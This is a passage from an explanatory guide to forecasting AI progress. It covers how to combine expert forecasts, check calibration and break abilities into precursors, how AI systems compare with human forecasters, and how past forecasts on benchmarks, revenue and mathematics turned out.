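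Discussion helps people share facts and notice mistakes, but it can also make them defer to whoever is most senior or most confident. A reasonable compromise is to collect forecasts and reasons privately, circulate the reasons without names, and let everybody revise in private. The organiser can keep both rounds and compare them. If the forecasts moved closer together but the second set of reasons contains no new facts, the organiser shouldn't treat the narrower spread as greater certainty.

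### Combining the answers

The median is a good default for a single quantity because a few extreme answers can't move it much. If three experts forecast time horizons of 10, 100 and 1,000 hours, the median is 100 and the average is 370, which mostly reflects the highest answer. LEAP uses averages for scenarios whose probabilities must add up to 100 percent, because medians may not. Suppose three experts divide their probability among slow, moderate and rapid progress as 60/30/10, 20/60/20 and 10/20/70. The medians are 20, 30 and 20, which add up to only 70 percent.

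The width of a group forecast needs more care. Each expert is uncertain, and the experts also disagree with each other. Murphy and colleagues measured both, and found that individual uncertainty made up 49 percent of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts and disagreement made up 51 percent. The general rule is

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central forecasts

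If three experts forecast benchmark scores of 50, 65 and 80 percent, each with a standard deviation of 12 points, the average of their variances is 12², or 144. The variance of their central forecasts is (15² + 0² + 15²)/3, or 150. The total variance is 294, divided between these two components almost exactly as LEAP's was, and the combined standard deviation is about 17 points.

The typical expert's range is therefore about 30 percent too narrow to use as the group's range. The spread of the experts' central forecasts is just as misleading. Charts often show it as a shaded band that looks like a confidence interval, and Murphy and colleagues warn readers not to interpret their own band that way.

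Repeating a survey shows how views change, as long as the same people answer the same question. If the sceptics drop out between two rounds, the median will rise even though nobody has changed their mind. An analyst can avoid this problem by comparing only the answers of people who took part in both rounds. LEAP plans to continue its monthly surveys through 2028 and to repeat many questions.

### Ranges that are too narrow

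Organisers can sometimes tell that a group is overconfident before they know the outcome. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers 30 questions about 2027 and 2030, on subjects ranging from laundry robots to the value of AI companies. For quantities, he asked for a range they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer.

One question was what share of the other participants in a well-known programming contest the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat. In *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), published 11 weeks later, Carlini showed that at most half of the readers' ranges could contain the result, whatever it was. If the readers had been well calibrated, about nine in ten ranges would have contained it. Readers could have answered "0 to 100 percent" to be safe, but they chose narrow ranges in different places. He found the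 same overconfidence on every question, among both enthusiasts and sceptics.

If four people gave ranges of 30–50, 55–75, 70–90 and 85–98 percent, at least two of them would have to be wrong, because no value is in more than two of the ranges. This check for overconfidence only works when people disagree. If all four had answered 70–80 percent, they could have been just as overconfident, but nobody could have known until the contest.

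Carlini's respondents were volunteers who read his website, and they had little reason to take much care over 30 ranges, so their results don't show how far off a paid panel would be. In Grace's survey, by contrast, Asterisk found only one outcome outside the experts' 90 percent ranges.

If the errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains the outcome half the time has to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90 percent of the time. In Carlini's example, the ranges contain the outcome half the time at best, so they may need to be wider still. It is better to train respondents first on questions with known answers, such as past benchmark scores they are unlikely to remember, and to show each person how often their ranges missed.

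### Expecting a slightly better chatbot

Experts can also be wrong together because they imagine future AI as today's products with fewer faults. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) gives several examples. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do a job only if a programmer could write rules for every situation. A few years later, when most successful systems learned to predict labels from examples, other economists described AI as a way to make prediction cheap. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do didn't mention question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics, all of which were prominent by 2025.

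Erdil finds the same assumption in Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7 percent over ten years. The estimate starts from the 20 percent of work, measured by wages, that language models could affect. It assumes that automation would pay for itself in 23 percent of that work, which leaves 4.6 percent of all work. A productivity gain of 17.6 percent on that share would raise output by about 0.8 percent, close to Acemoglu's figure. Because the 20 percent describes what models could already do, the estimate does not account for new abilities.

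Erdil thinks extending past trends is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but he recommends thinking about how hard a task is if AI can't do it at all. A forecaster can ask whether there is enough training data, whether a program can easily check the results, and whether evolution has made people unusually good at the task. On this view, AI should master scientific reasoning before it matches people at perception and movement, which our brains do very efficiently.

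This reasoning is more useful for predicting the order in which abilities will arrive than the dates. Erdil's calculation for human-level AI assumes that finding a good enough training algorithm could take anything from 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁵ operations, with each power of ten equally likely. A thousandfold increase in computing by 2030 covers three of those 15 powers, which gives a 20 percent chance. He halves this because the model could be wrong. The estimate depends almost entirely on the equal spread, which he chose because there was no obvious way to narrow it down.

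His main warning is about forecasts more than a few years ahead. Over one year, the next models probably will be improved versions of today's. For the third year, organisers can counter the bias by asking each respondent to name something no current model can do and estimate the chance that a model will be able to do it by then. They should ask this before showing any benchmark charts.

### Breaking an ability into precursors

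When an ability has no benchmark, a forecaster can look for precursors, which are earlier or simpler achievements that someone can measure. Suppose the question is whether an AI system will organise a two-day conference for 100 people by the end of 2029, on a fixed budget and without human help. The forecaster could choose three precursors:

1. An agent completes office projects lasting several weeks in a controlled test.
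2. An agent negotiates contracts with suppliers by phone and email, at prices similar to those a professional gets.
3. An agent handles a real budget for three months without a serious error or an unauthorised payment.

Each precursor needs its own date and resolution criteria. The panel then estimates the probability of each one, assuming the earlier ones have happened. It might give the first an 80 percent chance, the second 70 percent if the first happens, and the third 70 percent if both do. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 39 percent.

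People often multiply the separate probability of each precursor instead of its probability given that the earlier ones have happened. If those separate probabilities were 80, 60 and 50 percent, the result would be 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24 percent. That is too low because the same improvements in models would help with all three, so success at one makes the others more likely.

Even with all three precursors in place, something else could prevent the conference. If the panel gives it a 60 percent chance in that case and 5 percent otherwise, the overall forecast is 0.39 × 60 + 0.61 × 5, or about 27 percent. The same numbers show which precursor is most worth watching:

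| Precursor | Chance that it happens | Forecast if it does | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long office projects | 80% | 32% | 5% |
| Negotiation | 60% | 41% | 5% |
| Real budget | 50% | 48% | 5% |

Success at long office projects would barely change the forecast, because the panel already expects that success, but three months of reliable spending would nearly double the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute experimented with trees of conditional questions about AI from May 2022 to October 2023, and likewise calculated the value of the information each question would provide.

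A forecaster who can't find good precursors can choose tasks of different difficulty instead. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers five areas, including logistics, video and game design. In each, the author picked one task that AI had about an 80 percent chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20 percent chance. The two tasks give a range of difficulty, much as two quantiles give a range of scores. The author later judged the results with a lot of help from two AI models. This is quick, but it makes clear resolution criteria more important.

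### AI systems as forecasters

A forecaster can also ask AI systems the questions. These systems cost far less than a panel and can answer the same question every day. In 2026 they were nearly as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that settle within a few months.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. About half of a system's overall score comes from "dataset questions", which a program generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest comes from "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones,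 searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

"Indistinguishable" means the data can't rule out equal accuracy. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance about 41% of the time even if the two were equally accurate. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with the test's first quantile questions.

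Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes how much the result means. Its *Not So Fast* points out that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need little more than a database, and objects that systems may just be copying the market prices. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but *The copier line* supports the second objection. Of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably did better. Most three-year questions about AI capabilities have no busy market whose prices a system could copy.

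Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI systems with people in a tournament called FutureEval. In each season, a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best bots, which are AI systems that their developers have set up to answer the questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

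| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead of 0.26 points in the summer was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Their spring lead was also uncertain, and *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95 percent interval that runs from the bots being 4.87 points behind to 2.37 points ahead. The best individual forecasters were still people, with professionals taking the top four places in the summer. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding AI forecasts to an average doesn't help unless they are good.

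Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, attributes the improvement mainly to how much research a system can do. In half an hour, a system can do research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The systems still sometimes misapply probability, give too much weight to their own reasoning or miss connections that people would make. He compares recent tournament successes to exhibition matches because they were not strict head-to-head tests.

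### Forecasting scientific and AI progress

AI systems do much worse on a test closer to capability forecasting. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test called CUSP from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, including 1,141 in AI. They asked six models whether an advance would happen, which method would achieve it and when it would become public. The results below are for events after each model's training data ends.

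GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four options 79 percent of the time. It was right only 49 percent of the time about whether an advance would happen, and the other five models were also close to chance. All six tended to predict dates that were too late, with median errors from four months to more than two years. Their dates were most accurate for AI advances. In one example from April 2026, the record on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark for agents that use a computer, was 79.6 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 83 percent the next month, sooner than every model had predicted.

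The late dates are weaker evidence of a bias than they seem. CUSP contains only advances that had happened by March 2026, so forecasts that allowed for a later date count as too late. Suppose ten advances each have an even chance of arriving in 2025 or 2028. Forecasting "mid-2026" for all ten is reasonable, but a test in early 2026 would include only the advances that arrived in 2025, and every forecast would look late.

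The researchers also compared GPT-4o with people on 100 AI advances, giving both the same evidence. People were right about whether an advance would happen 73 percent of the time, while GPT-4o was right 52.5 percent of the time. But GPT-4o was an old model by then, and people answered after many of the events had taken place. The researchers told them to skip anything they recognised, but that can't fully remove the influence of news they had seen. The comparison shows that the questions were answerable, but it doesn't show how people would compare with the best current systems.

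### Why a few months are not three years

Most of the evidence that AI systems forecast well comes from short-term questions. FutureEval's main tournament restarts every four months, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), and ForecastBench adds a system to its main ranking 50 days after submission. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions with known answers are mostly the shortest-term ones.

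A forecaster can do well over a few months by finding the current value and allowing for a little change. Suppose one forecaster thinks time horizons double every four months and another every seven. After three months, their forecasts differ by a factor of 1.25, well within METR's measurement error. After three years, they differ by a factor of 14. The two forecasters would score about equally in a short tournament, although at most one of their three-year forecasts can be nearly right.

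Forecasts on long-term AI questions also tend to be right or wrong together. A new training method could raise 100 benchmark scores at once, and a forecaster who didn't expect it would be wrong about all of them. If the errors on 100 questions have a correlation of 0.3, their average is only about as informative as the average from three independent questions, so a good result could be luck.

The same doubts apply to human forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study which found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But 300 days is still less than a third of three years.

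AI systems are also hard to test fairly. Developers can backtest them by giving them only documents from the time, but the underlying model must not have learned the outcomes in training. GPT-5.4's training data ends in August 2025, so nobody can finish a fair three-year test of it before August 2028, when much better models will probably have replaced it. Older models provide only limited evidence, because one model's record is a poor guide to another's. CUSP includes two models whose training data ended in late 2023. GPT-4o's median date was 26 months too late, while Llama 3.3's was only four months too late.

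Asking about precursors makes better use of what AI systems can do now. A question such as whether an agent will pass the budget test by next June will have an answer within months, and an AI system can search for news about it every day. People can concentrate on the conditional estimates, such as how much a pass would raise the chances of the full ability in 2029. Neither people nor AI systems have a track record on these estimates yet.

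## How forecasts made one to three years ahead have turned out

Forecasters have made numerical predictions about AI with specific dates since at least 2021, and some can now be checked. The few made about three years ahead were far too low. One-year forecasts of benchmark scores were often close and sometimes too high, but those of revenue were much too low.

### The contests of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on several benchmarks for each of the next four summers. One was MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9 percent. The median forecast was 12.7 percent for June 2022 and about 50 percent for June 2025. Google announced a score of 50.3 percent in the last days of June 2022, three years earlier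 than forecast. On MMLU, the forecast for June 2022 was 57.1 percent and the best score was 67.5 percent. But the forecasters overestimated progress in making models resist images altered to fool them.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament followed between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of their 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred:

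| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were clearly less wrong than the superforecasters, but their Brier scores were only slightly better. On the olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6 percent scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3 percent scores 0.95, both close to the worst possible score of 1. Those forecasts are equivalent to chances of about 1 in 12 and 1 in 43, a large difference for someone deciding whether to prepare for the event.

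Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so their low AI forecasts didn't come from a general habit of expecting little progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

The Institute also compared participants' forecasts with two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either rule. The median of their forecasts was roughly one standard deviation better than a typical individual's, enough to move from the middle of a field of competitors to about the top sixth. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

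The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison also combines all subjects, so it can't show how well the trend rule did on AI questions alone. The no-change rule would have predicted MATH scores very poorly.

### Forecasts for 2025

The largest set of one-year forecasts comes from a survey that was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes the questions, which 421 people answered. Epoch AI published the final comparison:

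| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Value when people answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
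| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two rows have a second starting value because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. This matters most for FrontierMath, where the combined median forecast of 40 percent looks almost perfect. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and those made afterwards were about 10 points too high. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the leaderboard has 138 people who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. The combined median was accurate only because of this mix.

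Wrong starting values explain part of several other errors. The organisers told respondents that the Cybench record was 35 percent, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1. Forecasting a rise from 35 to 62 percent means tripling the odds of success. Tripling them from 45 percent gives 71 percent, which is about half as far from the outcome as 62 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, the starting value of 71.7 percent for o3 was too high, because AI Digest counts it as the best of five attempts. The record for a single attempt was 62 percent. For someone who forecast a rise from 71.7 to 88 percent, the same change in odds from 62 percent would have given about 83 percent, 2 points above the outcome.

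The error in the revenue forecast is harder to explain this way. The $4.7 billion baseline relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the total for December 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast assumed 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $22 billion from the corrected baseline. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, faster than the two- to threefold growth that many respondents said they were extrapolating.

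The outcomes in the table are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks in the question. Epoch AI first published the comparison with an OSWorld figure of 66.3 percent, and its staff later raised it to 72.6 percent, but the forecast was too low by either figure.

Respondents could also give ranges that they were 80 percent sure would contain the outcome. Across all seven questions, 702 of 906 valid ranges (77 percent) contained it. The share was 81 percent for the benchmarks and 58 percent for revenue. Carlini's readers did far worse, but fewer than half of the respondents to each question gave a valid range, and those who did were probably more careful than the rest.

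Other forecasters set their benchmark forecasts too high. The community forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7 percent, with a middle range from 52 to 78.5. The outcome, 40.7 percent, was well below that range, though only 15 people had taken part. Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, registered her forecasts for the AI Digest survey a week before the o3 announcement. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her revenue forecast of $17 billion was about as wrong as the median respondent's.

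One disputed outcome strongly affects the score on the survey's questions about dangerous abilities. Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In mid-2025 AI Digest expected to void the weapons question because OpenAI had replaced its rating system, but the final comparison counts all three as "yes". This gives the three medians a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time. Excluding the weapons question improves the score to 0.14.

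Many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. Epoch AI links the error to another 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much models could help. The typical participant didn't expect a model to match a team of expert virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did in 2025.

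### Forecasts for 2026

Within months, models surpassed several forecasts made by LEAP's experts. In a survey conducted in November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

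In a later review, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer and LEAP panellist Benjamin Todd (2026) instead puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53 percent. According to a reader's comment on the Institute's post, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Solving eight would give 53 percent, so the two outcomes may be just three problems apart. The median forecast amounts to about two problems, which is too low on either figure, but with so few problems the exact size of the miss means little.

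On FrontierMath, Todd forecast scores of 32 percent for the end of 2026 and 97 percent for 2030, higher than most panellists' forecasts. He reports actual scores of 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. His series appears to cover the three easier tiers, since it agrees with the 40.7 percent from the 2025 survey, while the 97.6 percent reported for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is for Tier 4, the hardest problems. Epoch AI had also corrected many of the problems by then, so the later scores aren't strictly for the test the panel was forecasting, though the corrections are unlikely to explain most of the rise.

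Todd identifies two causes of his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old and new trends. He also thought in percentage points, which made gains from a low score look smaller than they were.

Two forecasts of general progress that Cotra made in January for 2026 clearly show the first of these errors. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, she extended the recent pace of 15.5 points a year from the record of 154, which gave 169 by the end of December. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September, about 3 points above her projection for that month. For METR's 50 percent time horizon, she extended the slower trend since 2019 and raised the result a little, to 24 hours. Her forecast implies a doubling every 173 days, which falls between METR's estimates from the data since 2019 and the data since 2023.

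Within weeks, METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that a horizon of only 24 hours in December was no longer very plausible, and guessed it would be over 100 hours. Her strongest evidence was that, of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once. Her forecast was probably too low, but METR's later estimates are too imprecise to confirm that.

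Her ten practical forecasts, an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, did better. *Hurtling through 2026* gives their status in mid-August:

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Task with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
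| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: nearly done | Make a film of festival quality: not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour game: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest olympiad problem: done | Write a paper for a top journal: disputed |

Cotra expected about four successes in the middle column and one in the last column by the end of the year. With four and a half months left, the count was already close to that. She estimates that milestones are arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she predicted. Mathematics is furthest ahead of her forecast, while logistics and video are roughly on schedule.

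Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP also asked for forecasts of METR's 80 percent horizon at the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the model's horizon as 3 hours and 6 minutes, just below the expert median. METR's charts have also shown about 4 hours, which would already be above that median. Todd writes that models passed 3 hours in April, perhaps because he dates the result by the model's release.

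The same experts' forecast for 2030 fits poorly with their forecast for December. The December forecast implies that the horizon doubles every seven months in 2026. But they didn't expect it to reach 8 hours until 2030, which implies a doubling only every two and a half to three years after 2026. Both forecasts could be right only if growth slowed abruptly. The organisers could have caught this by showing each respondent the growth rate their answers implied.

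Revenue forecasts were too low again. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high.

### Unsolved mathematics

Nobody can yet score the forecast with the largest apparent error. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve an outstanding mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. If the proof is correct, the median estimate was about 28 years too late. Outside mathematicians haven't confirmed the proof, and Todd expects formal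 validation could take several years.

LEAP's experts were closer. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 of them for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median forecasts were 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Todd estimated 7 percent by the end of 2027.

Some experts gave low answers because of the prize rules rather than the mathematics. At least two years must pass between publication and an award, and for the only prize so far the gap was more than seven years. If the question requires an award, a correct proof from September 2026 would still count as "no" for 2027. Experts who gave high answers often pointed to the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. The claimed proof came from a different company,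 about two months after that period ended.

Other results have firmer support. Multiple systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad. By August, AI agents had produced proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and according to *Hurtling through 2026*, proof-checking software had verified them. The software checks that each step follows from the last, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. In October, OpenAI claimed to have solved hundreds more problems but warned that results without a machine-checked proof could contain errors. Forecasters should leave these claims out of their records until someone outside the company has checked them.

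### Forecasts that were too early

Some forecasts instead predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that by the end of 2025 the quantities forecast in the scenario had changed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, a year of events in the scenario takes about 18 months. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75 percent, or 16 months for each year in the scenario. Todd quotes an estimate of 70 to 90 percent from a later update by the same group.

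The estimates differ because they use data from different dates, but the averaging method also matters. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped their predictions by category and got 58 to 66 percent. Without grouping, the mean is 75 percent and the median is 84 percent. They think the grouped figure is the better guide.

The overall pace also obscures both overestimates and underestimates. The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score reaching 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5 percent. It put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion at the end of 2025, when the actual figure was about $20 billion. By September 2026 the revenue gap had widened. The scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion, while Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion.

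For time horizons, the forecast's accuracy depends on which curve is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the central path of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in a graph that the group had published with an error in it. Forecasters can avoid this problem by publishing the numbers along with the chart.

Company leaders have mostly predicted advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks three of their forecasts for 2025 as missed. Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90 percent of code, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce. The ledger has only five settled forecasts and focuses on the "loudest" predictions. Altman's grade is also debatable, because nobody defined what joining the workforce meant. Todd judges the leaders more kindly,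 and thinks someone who assumed that events promised in six months would take 6 to 18 months would have done well.

Wrong dates are also the main problem in a longer record. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018, with 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. For example, it predicted in 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, and a year later it graded this as wrong because the deadline had passed. In its analysis of predictions up to 2024, which gives half credit for partial successes, those about research scored 63 percent and those about investment and geopolitics scored 38 percent. The report gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate its calibration, and its authors grade their own predictions.

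One extrapolation of AI performance gave a date that was probably a few months too late. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended a straight line through AI systems' scores on ForecastBench. The line reached the level of superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 the institute concluded that the best systems had probably reached that level. This is well inside the interval, but the interval was more than two years wide, so the outcome was likely to fall within it.

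### How much the record can prove

Arranging the main cases by how far ahead people were looking shows where the evidence is thin:

| Time ahead | Forecasters and date | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| 8 months | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | Open; 3.1 hours by May |
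| 10 months | Steinhardt's contest, August 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 1 year | AI Digest survey, winter 2024–25 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| 1 year | AI Digest survey, winter 2024–25 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| 1 year | Metaculus, from December 2024 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 65.7% | 40.7% |
| 1 year | AI Digest survey, winter 2024–25 | Revenue of three companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
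| 1 year | LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| 1 year | Cotra, January 2026 | METR's 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | Open; at least 16 hours by May |
| 2 years | LEAP experts, summer 2025 | AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% chance | Open; claim not verified |
| 3 years | Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened |
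| 4 years | Steinhardt's contest, August 2021 | MATH, June 2025 | About 50% | Passed in June 2022 |

Only two groups in the table made forecasts three or more years ahead that have been settled. Both made them before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and both were asked about MATH and MMLU. They were wrong about the same thing, so their errors are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

The tournament's four AI questions aren't independent either. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the four would provide about as much information as 1.6 independent questions. All the results come from a few years of unusually fast progress, when anyone who habitually expected more progress than others did would have looked skilful on most questions. No group has had to forecast through a slowdown since 2021.

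Reviews written before a deadline make underestimates look more common than they are. A record score can't fall, so a forecast for December that is too low can be proved wrong in June, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the end of the year. Suppose a forecaster makes ten such forecasts, five too low and five too high. If models pass three of the low ones by August, a review that month will show three errors, all underestimates. Todd's October comparison and Cotra's August one both have this bias. The AI Digest survey doesn't, because its organisers scored every question after the deadline, and its benchmark errors included both overestimates and underestimates.

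The record also reflects selection, because few people publish numerical forecasts and then grade them in public, and those who do are unusually interested in the subject. The AI Digest respondents mostly came from the organisers' own followers, and half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their good result on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how a typical panel of experts would have done.

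A good short-term record also doesn't show whose long-term view is right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate on benchmarks (p = 0.39). The AI Futures Project suggests that, taken naively, the accurate benchmark forecasts put the world on course for such machines in 2030, but people who expected them later could cite their own accuracy in the same way. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions was likewise unrelated to people's estimates of existential risk.

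Forecasting methods can be compared fairly only when they answer the same question, which is rare. On SWE-bench Verified, a study that extended trends came slightly closer than the AI Digest survey, but one question can't establish that its method is better. FrontierMath allows a comparison between groups of forecasters. Because a record can't fall, anyone who expected 40 percent by the end of 2025 also had to expect at least 40 percent by the end of 2026. Most LEAP panellists forecast less than Todd's 32 percent for the end of 2026, although they answered more than six months after the AI Digest respondents and could see more results. The self-selected AI Digest respondents did better than the carefully recruited LEAP panel, probably because they took rapid progress for granted.

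METR's 80 percent horizon is the best current test of people against trends. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 and using METR's three doubling times for the 50 percent horizon, the forecasts for the end of the year are:

| Source of the forecast | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| LEAP experts, median | 3.4 hours |
| Trend since 2019 | 3.7 hours |
| Trend since 2023 | 5.8 hours |
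| Todd | 6 hours |
| Trend since 2024 | 11 hours |

The experts' median is close to the slowest trend, and Todd's forecast is close to the middle one. The trends differ from each other by more than the people's forecasts do, so "the trend rule" would score very differently depending on the window chosen. The starting point also matters. From the 3.1 hours that METR published on 8 May, even the slowest trend reaches about 7 hours by the end of December, twice what the experts expected.

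## Putting a forecast together and judging someone else's

A complete forecast needs a starting value, one or more growth rates, a weight for each rate and an allowance for error. The example here forecasts the best ECI score one and three years after September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra set a record of 167. Its weights are judgements, and a reader who prefers different ones can redo the arithmetic.

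### Choosing the starting value

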